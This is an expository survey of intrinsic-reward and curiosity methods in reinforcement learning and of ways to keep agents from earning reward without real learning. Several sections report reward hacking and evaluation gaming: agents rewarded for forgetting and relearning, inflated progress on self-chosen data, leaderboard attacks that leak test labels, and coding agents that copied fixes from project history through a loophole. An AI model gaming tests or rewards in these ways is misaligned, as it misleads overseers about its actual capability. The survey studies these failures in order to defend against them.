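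Following the theory more closely is slow because it means re-encoding a lifetime of data after every improvement. Schmidhuber therefore lets the compressor run in the background, partly during "sleep". Rewards may then arrive long after the actions that earned them, and the learning algorithm has to work out which actions those were. Schmidhuber left open the question of when progress could be measured accurately without frequent tests on the whole history.

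Even a perfect compressor would not always lead an agent to the most informative data. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* for a compressor that always finds the best two-part code. Unlike Moshe Looks's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's objections about pseudorandom and encrypted data, their argument does not depend on limited computing power. In their example, an agent faces two buttons. One reveals a hidden bit that determines which of two worlds the agent is in, and the other tosses a fair coin. Whatever appears first is then repeated forever. The two buttons produce the same kinds of history, so a compressor given only the history cannot distinguish the informative button from the other. For at least one way of wiring the buttons, some policy earns the maximum total reward while pressing the uninformative button. A reward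 for information gain about the hidden bit would give 1 bit for the informative button and nothing for the other. The theorem does not show that every reward-maximising policy fails, and it does not apply if the compressor is also given the wiring of the buttons.

### Science, art and jokes

Schmidhuber argues that scientists, artists and comedians are all driven by compression progress. A physicist looks for a law that shortens the record of observations. A painter or comedian combines familiar things in a way that exposes a regularity they share, so the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the separate parts. The theory also explains why music can be boring. A song heard ten times in a row has nothing left to compress, and one in a wholly unfamiliar style seems too irregular to learn. He suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because its structure is harder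 for most listeners to find. The claim covers only pleasure that comes from learning, which excludes, for example, the pleasure of a song that recalls a first kiss.

The evidence in the 2008 paper is thin. Schmidhuber shows two of his own drawings, a woman's face and a butterfly beside a vase, both constructed from simple geometric rules. He reports that some people find the face beautiful, and that people who understand how he made the butterfly drawing tend to like it more, but he gives no measurements. He also recalls grinning whenever he improved at juggling. The only experimental result he cites is Itti and Baldi's finding that Bayesian surprise predicted some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier methods. That is evidence that information gain affects where people look, but it does not show that compression progress is what they enjoy in a painting or a joke.

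The theory is also hard to refute by example, because one can explain almost any taste by assuming that the listener's internal compressor is good at some patterns and bad at others. Schmidhuber acknowledged that most of his evidence was anecdotal and proposed a direct test, in which volunteers would learn to predict sequences of events and rate their enjoyment as they went. If he is right, enjoyment should peak when their predictions are improving fastest and disappear once the predictions are perfect or stop improving.

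## Telling learnable data from random noise

An agent rewarded for learning progress or compression progress would ignore noise if it could measure that progress exactly, because the total reward from television static could never exceed the gap between the model's initial error and the lowest error the randomness allows. But an agent sees one frame at a time, and the simplest estimates of progress from single frames reward noise. Later methods subtract the noise the model predicts, compare its error with a forecast of its earlier error, or measure progress from the model's weights.

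### How noise gets into the estimate

A neural network learns from an observation by moving its weights along a gradient, the direction that reduces its error on that observation fastest. Graves and colleagues analysed a cheap reward, the squared length of this gradient, which approximates how much one training step reduces the error on the same observation. Averaged over many observations from one source, it has two parts:

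average of ‖g‖² = ‖average of g‖² + variance of g

where g is the gradient. The first part is real progress, because a small step reduces the average error only to the extent that the gradients agree. The second part is a bonus for noise. Once a model has learned the average brightness of static, a bright frame pushes its prediction up and a dark frame pushes it down. If every push has size 1, the average push is zero, but the agent receives a reward of 1 for each frame.

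Graves and colleagues also tested a version that draws a second observation from the same source and measures the fall in error on that observation. This removes the bias but makes individual rewards more erratic. A second observation was easy to get in their experiments because a program chose between training tasks. To get one, an agent in a maze would have to return to the same place and repeat the same action.

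Bhaskara and Wang measured how much random noise harms curiosity-driven learning on a 30-by-30 grid. In one half, each cell always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, every visit to a cell produced a new random pattern. After 35,000 steps, the world model of an agent that moved at random had an average error of 2.35 on the learnable half. An agent rewarded for the fall in error on the observation it had just trained on did worse, with an error of 2.94. An agent rewarded for the error itself ended at 7.11, no better than predicting mid-grey for every pixel.

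### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, kept prediction error as the reward but subtracted the error that the model expects from noise. They called the result an aleatoric mapping agent (AMA). Its world model has two outputs for each pixel of the next observation, a predicted value μ and a predicted variance σ². Training minimises

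(s′ − μ)² / σ² + λ log σ²

for each pixel, where s′ is the value that actually appears. A larger σ² reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction, but the second term makes it costly to predict a large variance everywhere. The reward is

r_intrinsic = sum over pixels of [(s′ − μ)² − η σ²]

The designer chooses both λ and η.

The method targets one component of the error. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, divides expected squared error into noise, variance (how much the prediction depends on the particular data seen so far) and bias (systematic misfit). A curious agent should look for high variance, because more data would reduce it, but the agent can observe only the total error.

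The first test involved no choices by an agent. A network received pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. If the first digit was a 0, the second was the identical image, and if the first was a 1, the second was a random digit from 2 to 9. When the reward was plain prediction error, the random pairs consistently produced much higher rewards than the predictable ones. With AMA, the two rewards became equal.

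The agents then explored MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms and doors, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. With this noise, an agent rewarded for prediction error visited far fewer places, while AMA was almost unaffected. An ensemble also explored well despite the noise, but Random Network Distillation (RND) did not. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs. AMA kept exploring, but the ensemble and RND agents became trapped. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the ensemble and RND fail when a trap contains many new images. Without the photographs, however, RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) did better than AMA.

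They also found a built-in noisy TV in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the banks move to random positions each time the player's car leaves one maze and enters another. An agent with ICM's reward went in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. The AMA agent avoided this trap. It learned to avoid police chases by robbing no banks, and some runs then explored the mazes for very long periods. One of the five runs stopped exploring.

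AMA's success depended on λ and η. If a pixel's squared error averages e, the training loss is smallest at σ² = e/λ, so a fully trained AMA subtracts η/λ times the noise. Arranging the published results by this ratio makes the pattern clear:

| Game and measure | η/λ | Without noisy TV | With noisy TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario, furthest distance | 0.2 | 1,092 | 451 |
| | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| | 1 | 725 | 814 |
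| | 2 | 616 | 715 |
| | 20 | 598 | 641 |
| MiniGrid, new states visited | 0.1 | 44 | 3 |
| | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| | 5 | 100 | 70 |
| | 10 | 100 | 92 |
| | 20 | 115 | 107 |

Subtracting too little noise left the agent vulnerable to static in both games. Subtracting exactly the right amount worked in Mario but failed in MiniGrid, perhaps because the MiniGrid agents replaced negative rewards with zero. If the reward for static fluctuates around zero, replacing its negative values with zero makes the average positive.

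The main experiments used a ratio of 2 in Mario and 10 in MiniGrid, so AMA subtracted more than the noise. This protects the agent from static but could drive it away from places where noise and learnable structure occur together. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not be exact and that the predicted variance may be unreliable in unfamiliar places.

Bhaskara and Wang's method trains a second network, the critic, to predict the error that remains after each update, so λ doesn't have to be set. The reward is the current error minus the critic's prediction. On their grid, this reward lowered the error on the learnable half to 1.86, close to the 1.74 reached by a version given the true noise levels. The critic learned the noise level of the random half within about 400 steps, long before the world model had finished learning the learnable half.

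Learning the noise level quickly has a possible drawback. If a pattern takes thousands of observations to learn, the error after one update is nearly as large as before. A critic trained on these errors would treat the pattern as noise until the world model began to improve. The grid experiment did not test this, because neighbouring cells showed shifted copies of the same pattern, which made learning easier.

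### Forecasting the previous model's error

Zhibo Hou, Zhiyu An and Wan Du returned to rewarding progress in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025, revised in 2026). Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), estimates how badly the previous version of the world model would have done on the current observation. It works as follows:

1. The world model predicts the next observation. The agent acts, and LPM calculates the logarithm of the mean squared error, ε.
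2. LPM stores the observation, the action and ε in a short queue of about 100 entries. It also adds the full transition to the world model's training data.
3. A second network, the error model, predicts ε from the observation and the action. It has trained on errors made before the world model's last update, so its output estimates the previous model's error.
4. The reward is the error model's prediction minus the current ε. It is zero until the queue is full.
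5. After a fixed number of steps, both networks train on their stored data, and the cycle repeats.

In symbols,

r_intrinsic = predicted log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

The previous and current models have the same average error on static, so the reward averages zero once the error model is accurate. Like Achiam and Sastry's method, LPM scores each observation before the world model trains on it.

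The logarithm makes the reward depend on relative improvement. In the earlier three-source example, each update cut the error on the door mechanism by 20%. LPM would give a reward of 0.45 for every such update, even after the error had become too small to matter. In practice the error eventually stops shrinking, but until then LPM can keep rewarding tiny improvements.

### What the theorem proves

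Hou, An and Du call LPM's reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain. That would mean that an observation with more information gain always receives a larger reward. Their theorem proves something weaker. It assumes that the likelihood of the data D under a candidate model θ depends only on that model's mean squared error:

log P(D | θ) = −c · log MSE(θ) + constant

where c is a positive number, equal to half the number of observations in the standard case. The theorem then defines the reward as the log error averaged over the agent's prior beliefs, minus the log error of the best-fitting model. It proves that

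r_intrinsic ≥ information gain / c

and, under a further condition, that one is zero exactly when the other is.

Even if one quantity is a lower bound on another, the two need not rise together. Suppose an agent assigns probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% to models A, B and C. In one case, the data are equally likely under A and C but 16 times less likely under B. In another, they are equally likely under A and B but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely under C. A thousand observations would produce this second ratio if C's mean squared error were four times that of the others.

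| | Information gain, in bits | Reward × c, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against B | 0.66 | 1.96 |
| Evidence against C | 0.01 | 10 |

The evidence against C receives five times the reward, although it provides far less information. The agent had almost dismissed C already, so ruling C out hardly changes its beliefs. But C's error is so large that it still raises the average log error a lot. Both cases satisfy the theorem, so it does not support the word "monotone".

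The theorem guarantees that the reward is not too small when the agent learns something. Showing that the reward resists noise would require an upper bound, so that an agent watching static gets little reward when it learns almost nothing. The theorem's calculation also averages over all the models the agent considers possible, while the algorithm's error model averages one network's errors over a queue of recent observations.

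*Beyond Noisy-TVs* uses a second theorem to argue that the error model is necessary. According to the theorem, the reward can be negative without an average over models, even when the information gain is positive. The proof relies on a model that fits the data better than the reference model. But no such model exists if the reference is the best-fitting one, as the researchers recommend.

The error model also has a practical drawback, because it leaves more noise in each reward. Achiam and Sastry subtracted an old model's score from the current model's, which cancelled much of the noise in the observation. LPM subtracts the actual error from the error model's forecast, so the noise cancels only on average. The advantage is that LPM doesn't need to keep and run an old copy of the model.

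### How LPM performed

The experiments support LPM better than the theorems do. On the MNIST pairs, LPM's rewards for predictable and random pairs were similar from the start, and both reached about zero after 150 training steps. AMA took about 400 steps and rewarded the two kinds of pair differently along the way, so an agent using it would have favoured the random pairs for a time. A third method, Episodic Novelty through Temporal Distance (EDT), which rewards observations far from anything seen earlier in the same episode, continued to favour the random pairs.

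The next test used a three-room maze in the 3D simulator MiniWorld, with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. It had three versions, each run with ten random seeds:

- In the noise-free maze, EDT covered the most ground, with 1,276 places. LPM's published average across the three versions implies that it visited about 1,269.
- With a wall of random pixels in the middle room, LPM came first with 1,434.
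- When standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph, LPM again came first, with 1,340.

LPM therefore matched the best other method when there was no noise and beat it when noise was added. LPM also visited more places with the noisy wall than without it. There is no obvious reason for random pixels to help, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

The results on MountainCar, the car-in-a-valley task, show a drawback. The researchers replaced the usual reward with three reward points at random positions, and divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and returned random readings. The table gives the percentage of bins that each method reached, averaged over five seeds.

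| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| ICM features | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| AMA | 33.0 | 13.2 |

LPM lost the least coverage to noise, but without noise it was well behind the ensemble. A method that explores little can lose only a little coverage when noise is added, so a small loss doesn't show that the method explores well. LPM's lead in the noisy version is also uncertain, because it is 6 points and the reported margin on LPM's score is 14.6. An engineer who expected little noise would have reason to choose the ensemble, if they had the extra compute it needs.

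The researchers compared the methods on three Atari games, Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Up'n Down, each with and without an idle action that showed random photographs. LPM had the highest score in four of the six versions. With the photographs added, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and barely changed in Ms. Pac-Man. A bonus based on distances between states scored highest on the unmodified Space Invaders, but its score fell to zero when the photographs were added.

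LPM also began to score on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 40 to 50 million. Its intrinsic reward faded as the agent finished exploring the familiar rooms, then jumped when it entered a new area. This is evidence that a progress reward can recover after falling close to zero. In a MiniGrid maze with deadly lava, however, LPM did only about as well as ICM.

### Looking for progress in the weights

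LPM and the methods before it infer learning from prediction errors. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, argue that error is an incomplete measure of learning. Error can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, and it sometimes rises before it falls. A reward for falling error would be zero on the plateau and negative during the rise, even if the network was learning something it would later use.

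Their alternative, Gradient-Momentum Coupling (GMC), measures whether an observation pushes on weights that have recently been moving in a consistent direction. Momentum is a running average of past gradients. After each batch of training data,

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

where g is the new gradient and β is 0.999, so the average covers roughly the last thousand batches. Gradients that keep pointing the same way build up in m, while those that point in random directions mostly cancel. The reward for an observation x is

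r_intrinsic(x) = (1/√d) · Σᵢ | gᵢ(x) · mᵢ / sᵢ |

where the sum runs over all d weights, gᵢ(x) is the gradient of the error on x with respect to weight i, and mᵢ is that weight's momentum. The scale sᵢ is usually the running average of the squared gradient. It prevents weights with large gradients from dominating the sum. A minimum based on the weight's own size keeps the division from producing huge values when the gradients become small. The absolute value means that an observation also earns reward for pushing against the current direction of learning.

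An example with a single weight shows how this filters noise. If every gradient is +1, the momentum approaches 1, and so does each observation's contribution to the sum. If gradients are +1 or −1 at random, the momentum stays around 0.02 in size, so each observation contributes about 0.02. The squared gradient would be 1 in both cases.

The filter is weaker in a full network because momentum reflects everything the model has recently trained on. A noisy observation can still earn reward by affecting weights that other data is already changing. GMC's resistance to noise therefore has to be tested as well as derived from the formula.

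Linke and colleagues had also rewarded weight changes, but relied on each learner to reduce its step size when data was noisy. GMC instead builds the noise filter into the reward and leaves the learner's training method unchanged.

### Noisy labels and quick wins

Blad and colleagues tested GMC on an image classifier, with a second network choosing which kind of image the classifier trained on. They divided the ten classes of an image dataset into groups of one, two, three and four. Each time an image appeared, its label was a random class from its group, so even the best possible model would get an average of 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% of the labels wrong in the respective groups. The prediction-error reward concentrated training on the noisiest group, while GMC spread training almost evenly across the four groups.

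In another version of the test, each image had one fixed label, drawn at random from its group. The classifier could then learn every label, but only by memorising many of them. The table compares how quickly overall loss fell under each reward, measured as the area under the loss curve divided by the area when images were chosen at random. Lower is better, and random choice scores 1.00.

| Reward | Changing labels, CIFAR-10 | Changing labels, MNIST | Fixed labels, CIFAR-10 | Fixed labels, MNIST |
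|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Squared gradient | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Measured change in loss | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| GMC | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.96 |

With changing labels, GMC avoided the harm done by prediction error, but it was hardly better than random choice. It developed a slight bias against the noise-free group once training levelled off. By then the classifier made almost no errors on that group, so the group's gradients were close to zero, while the noisy groups still produced large gradients.

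With fixed labels on CIFAR-10, GMC first selected the groups whose loss was falling fastest, while prediction error started with the groups that had the highest loss. In one arrangement of the classes, a group was easy at first but hard to master. GMC selected it briefly, switched to other groups, and returned when there was little left to learn from them. This order is sensible, but it did not make learning faster on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST the prediction-error reward did better. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that GMC cannot distinguish memorising labels from learning that helps with a task.

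These tests do not settle the argument about plateaus. On CIFAR-10, the measured change in loss ranked the groups in the same order as GMC, although it fluctuated more. An experiment would need a case in which the two measures give conflicting results to show that GMC detects learning that the loss does not reveal. Blad and colleagues leave this for future work.

### Turning on the spot

GMC made a larger difference when an agent had to move around. Blad and colleagues used MiniGrid mazes of two, three, four and six rooms, with a single reward at the far end. Using 50 seeds per maze, they compared an agent with no intrinsic reward, one with ICM, and one that kept ICM's networks but replaced its prediction-error reward with GMC.

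In the two-room maze, the ICM agent did slightly worse than an agent with no intrinsic reward. With three or four rooms, ICM helped, but GMC helped more. With six rooms, ICM's advantage almost disappeared, while the GMC agent still solved the maze.

The likely reason is that the agent sees only a small area in front of it. When it turns, it sees parts of the room that the forward model could not have predicted from the previous observation. ICM's features preserve this information because it helps identify which way the agent turned. The prediction error therefore stays high, and the agent keeps turning. The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. In every maze, turning received a larger share of the intrinsic reward under ICM than under GMC, and in the six-room maze the ICM agent spent most of its steps turning.

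This forward model cannot predict the view after a turn, but the view is not irreducible noise. The walls stay fixed during an episode, so a model with memory could predict much of what the agent would see on turning back. GMC kept the agent moving by giving little reward for errors that this model could not reduce, including some that a better model could reduce.

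## Reward earned without lasting improvement

Better estimates of progress keep an agent away from static, but they don't guarantee that it ends up knowing more. An agent could forget something and earn a reward for relearning it, or steer towards data that makes its progress look large. In June 2026 two researchers proved that neither strategy works if the reward meets certain conditions. They then ran an experiment for each way of breaking those conditions.

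### Why the rewards add up to real improvement

Their proposal relies on a sealed audit, which is a fixed set or distribution of test data that the agent can neither choose, alter nor inspect. Let E(θ) be the average log-loss on the audit of a model with weights θ. After each update, the agent receives

r_t = E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t)

The reward is signed, so the agent loses reward whenever its audit loss rises. Over T updates, the rewards add up to

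[E(θ₀) − E(θ₁)] + [E(θ₁) − E(θ₂)] + … + [E(θ_{T−1}) − E(θ_T)] = E(θ₀) − E(θ_T)

When the rewards are added up, every loss between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the losses are 3.0, 2.2, 2.6 and 2.1, the rewards are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.5. They add up to 0.9, which is the model's overall improvement from 3.0 to 2.1.

The identity applies to undiscounted sums of rewards, but most reinforcement learning agents discount later rewards. With γ = 0.99, an agent that gains 1 bit now and loses it a hundred steps later keeps a discounted reward of 0.63, even though the improvement was temporary. The agent would still get more reward by remembering, because it would keep the full 1 bit.

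A standard technique called potential-based reward shaping also makes the discounted sum cancel. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task reward, where Φ is a score for each state. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that this never changes which policies are best. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), methods that convert curiosity rewards to this form in effect subtract everything the agent has collected at the last step of an episode. This suits an agent with a task, but an agent with no other reward would have no reason to learn. The audit reward lets the agent keep the reward it collected as long as it retains what it learned.

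### Small audits and noisy audits

A real audit contains a limited number of examples, n, and a model may do better on them than on the wider range of data they represent. Let Δ be the largest difference between the measured loss and the true loss for any model the agent could produce. The first measured loss is then at most Δ too high, and the last at most Δ too low, so

total measured reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

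The length of the run doesn't matter, because the measured rewards also cancel in the middle. If the agent can produce only N different models, and losses lie between 0 and R, a standard argument shows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ R · √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

With a million possible models, 10,000 test examples, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives Δ ≤ 0.03. The agent could therefore collect at most 0.06 more reward than its actual improvement justified. In the researchers' experiments, the error shrank in proportion to n^−0.527, close to the predicted n^−0.5.

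This formula is useless for large neural networks. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives Δ ≤ 23.5, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 2.2 billion examples. Tighter ways of counting models exist, but the guarantee is useful only if one of them gives a small Δ for the network in use.

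Noise in the audit itself also limits the total reward. The expected log-loss of any model equals the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the model's. Since this divergence is never negative, the loss cannot fall below the entropy, and the total reward cannot exceed the initial loss minus the entropy. Suppose the audit consists of the eight-channel television described earlier, whose entropy is 3 bits, and an untrained model has a loss of 3.4 bits. The agent can then earn at most 0.4 bits in total, however long it watches. If the television isn't in the audit, watching it earns a reward only if it improves the model's predictions of something that is.

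The researchers checked the core of this argument in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. This includes the cancelling sum, the 2Δ bound and the entropy floor. The bound takes Δ as given, and the formula for Δ above has a written proof that was not checked in Lean.

### Forgetting and relearning

Designers sometimes replace negative rewards with zero, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues did in their grid worlds. With a progress reward, this "clipping" means that forgetting is not penalised. If a model's audit loss alternates between 1 and 2, each full cycle gives a total reward of 1 with clipping and 0 without it. Rewarding the absolute size of the change, as some methods for ordering training tasks do, would reward the forgetting as well.

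The researchers moved a model back and forth between better and worse states to measure the effect. The clipped rewards added up to 1.417, while the signed rewards totalled −0.072 because the model ended slightly worse than it began.

Ordinary training can produce such cycles by accident. *CARVE* (2026) reports an experiment in which one policy trained on a family of cases called "circle", then on another called "hallway", then on circles again. After each stage, the policy was tested on the same 100 cases from each family.

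| Stage | Circles solved | Hallways solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16 | 29 |
| After circles | 80 | 15 |
| After hallways | 22 | 30 |
| After circles again | 75 | 27 |

A signed reward of one point per circle case would give 64 − 58 + 53 = 59 points, the actual improvement. A clipped reward would give 64 + 53 = 117 points, although there are only 100 cases to solve.

Models can also forget while training on one kind of task. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, studied language models that practise problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the others. When every attempt is correct, none is better than the others, so the problem stops contributing to training. Updates from other problems can then damage the model's ability to solve it. The model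 gave some wrong answers in 269 (about 21%) of 1,275 reviews of problems it had once solved on every attempt. The longer a review was delayed, the more ability the model had lost compared with a model that reviewed immediately.

Reviewing old material can be a good use of training time. Qin and colleagues used about 2% of training for it and raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 60.3 to 64.1. With a signed reward, an agent still gains from relearning, but only after being penalised for forgetting.

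### Progress on self-chosen data

A signed reward can also overpay if it measures each step on whatever data the agent is currently using. The sum is then

[E₁(θ₀) − E₁(θ₁)] + [E₂(θ₁) − E₂(θ₂)] + …

where E₁ is the loss on the first batch of data, E₂ the loss on the second, and so on. The terms E₁(θ₁) and E₂(θ₁) measure the same model on different data, so they no longer cancel. An agent could memorise 100 random digits on a wall, earn 332 bits, and move on to another wall. It could continue for as long as it found new walls, without getting better at opening doors.

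The circle and hallway results show how this interacts with forgetting. If the reward counts only the family that the policy is currently training on, the policy earns 64 points for circles, 15 for hallways as its hallway score rises from 15 to 30, and 53 for circles again, for a total of 132. An audit that always included both families would give 57 points. The first total is higher because the reward, although signed at every step, never included a family while the policy was forgetting it.

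In the experiment, the agent's progress was 29 to 30 when measured on its own data but 0.72 to 0.74 on the sealed audit, an overstatement of about 40-fold. Under the strongest bias in the choice of data, audit progress became slightly negative. But the 40-fold gap was already present at the lowest bias setting, so most of it probably came from measuring each step on different data rather than from the agent choosing examples that made its progress look larger.

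Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, found a milder version of the problem in language models learning to fix software bugs. Their training system retired a task once the model solved it in all eight attempts of a group, and never tested it again. The system counted retired tasks as solved to keep the reported score comparable as easy tasks disappeared. At step 450, 48% of tasks were retired and the score was 0.614, but the model averaged only 0.258 on the remaining tasks.

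The researchers then retested 900 retired tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model still scored about 0.95 on them at step 350, but only about 0.85 by step 500, while its training score held steady. Some of the decline came from malformed output, which the scoring penalised heavily, so the model may not have lost the ability to fix those bugs. A 9-billion-parameter model lost at most 0.013 on any of the three sets of tasks. Liu and colleagues were training on a task reward, and nothing in the system encouraged the smaller model to forget, but the scoring rule could not detect forgetting.

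### Memorising the audit

A fixed audit is useless if the agent can train on it. A model with enough capacity could memorise the answer to every audit question and still make confident wrong predictions everywhere else. In one experiment, a model trained directly on a reused test set showed apparent progress of +2.39, while its loss on fresh examples rose by 1.50. This result is consistent with the 2Δ bound, but it implies that Δ was at least 1.9 for such a flexible model.

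Agents may find the answers even when nobody gives them the test data. Liu and colleagues ran an evaluation with the network open and each software project's history left in place. The pass rate rose from 50% to 65%, and 19 of the 39 successful attempts used a loophole. In 17 of those 19, the model found the correct fix in the project's history. No attempt did this when the environment was sealed.

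### Learning the audit from its scores

Scores alone can gradually reveal a test set's labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on machine learning competitions. Suppose a leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. A contestant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses and keeps those that score above 50%, which typically beat chance by 0.6 percentage points. A majority vote among them on each label combines these small advantages and scores about 61%, though it would still score 50% on new labels.

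The statistical problem is that the contestant's later submissions depend on the test set through the earlier scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that limiting the information released about the test set limits the resulting overfitting. If all the feedback fits in k bits, there are at most 2^k possible feedback histories, so a given contestant can end up with at most 2^k different models, and 2^k can replace N in the formula for Δ. One of their algorithms, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the same result on the test data. If the two roughly agree, it only confirms the agreement. Otherwise it returns the test result with carefully chosen noise added.

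The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method, releases a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so the number of such improvements is limited, and the worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If every score were released, it could grow with the square root. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found a stronger attack that severely overfits the Ladder when the test set is small, because the released best score still reveals too much.

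The two researchers tested an attack of this kind on the audit reward. They queried an audit of 200 examples 8,000 times, trying to inflate the measured progress on a single grid cell. They counted the attack as successful if measured progress exceeded progress on fresh data by more than 2Δ, which was 1.64.

| How the audit releases scores | Overstatement | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full score every time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
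| Score on a fresh subsample | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One score only | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

An attack can exceed 2Δ because it uses the scores to build models that the calculation of Δ did not include. Larger audits also helped. With full scores, the attack always succeeded against audits of up to 800 examples and never against those of 3,200 or more. It also failed against the full-sized audit used in the main experiments. Fresh subsampling kept the overstatement just below the threshold.

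Some of these defences change the reward. The Ladder updates the released score only when the agent beats its previous best, so an agent rewarded for changes in that score would lose nothing by forgetting and couldn't earn more by relearning. The total reward would then reflect the best model the agent ever had, and the designer would need to keep a copy of that model. Releasing a single score at the end gives the agent no feedback on individual steps.

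It is less clear how often agents overfit a test set without trying to. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI research agents improve models on eight datasets, using scores from the same validation set as many as several hundred times. Performance on separate data improved along with the validation scores throughout. The agents did as well or slightly better when told only whether each model had beaten the best so far. A release rule as strict as the Ladder may therefore barely reduce performance.

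Bertran and colleagues then gave the agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. An agent trained to maximise an audit reward has the same incentive, so whether it can access the examples matters a great deal. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) warns that research agents can overfit to a score they repeatedly optimise, even without such instructions.

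### A comparison on grid puzzles

The main experiment tested whether the audit reward also helps a model learn. It used puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The puzzles came from generators, which are small programs that each produce many puzzles from one family of rules (*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, 2026).

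The model could practise on 24 learnable families and 8 families whose outputs were random. The same scheduling algorithm chose what to practise, and only the reward changed. Three baselines instead chose families uniformly at random, in rotation, or from the learnable ones alone. Each run lasted 5,000 training steps, and the table gives averages over 20 seeds. Accuracy is the share of "active" grid cells that the model predicted correctly on the audit.

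| Reward or rule | Accuracy | Practice spent on random families |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable families only | 0.391 | 0% |
| Audit reward | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Uniform choice | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Random Network Distillation (RND) | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Rotation | 0.371 | 25.0% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

The learner rewarded for prediction error spent half its practice on noise and did worst. The audit reward outperformed prediction error and ICM in all 20 seeds, and RND in 17. But it outperformed uniform choice, which needs no reward, by only 1.1 percentage points. Graves and colleagues had also found uniform choice surprisingly hard to beat. They suggested that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest dominate its updates anyway, so the network follows a rough curriculum without a scheduler.

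The audit reward also avoided noise only modestly. Random families made up 25% of the pool and 21.9% of the practice under this reward. Removing them completely raised accuracy by 1.5 points over uniform choice. The audit reward raised it by 1.1 points while cutting their share by only an eighth, so most of its advantage probably came from how it divided practice among the learnable families. ICM gave noise the smallest share of practice of any reward but still did worse than uniform choice, which suggests that it divided the remaining practice badly.

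The audit reward also had an advantage because its scores came from the kind of data the researchers used to measure final accuracy, while ICM and RND had no information about that data. The comparison is a fair test of whether audit scores are useful for scheduling, but it is weaker evidence about whether the audit reward is a better form of curiosity for an agent that doesn't know what it will face later.

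### Choosing what goes into the audit

The guarantee applies only to what the audit measures. If an audit contains doors but no stairs, an agent gets no reward for learning to climb, and no penalty if practising on doors makes it worse at climbing. Someone has to choose what the audit includes before the agent starts exploring. This may be manageable for a household robot, because the designer knows roughly what it will have to do. A program meant to discover new science is harder to audit, since its most valuable findings may concern questions that nobody thought to include.

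Even within the audit, a lower log-loss doesn't always mean better answers. Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions but gives its chosen answer a probability of only 60%. Raising that probability to 90% cuts its loss from 0.80 to 0.47 bits per question without changing a single answer. The model's stated confidence is now more accurate, which is a real improvement, but a designer who cares only about correct answers would be rewarding something else.

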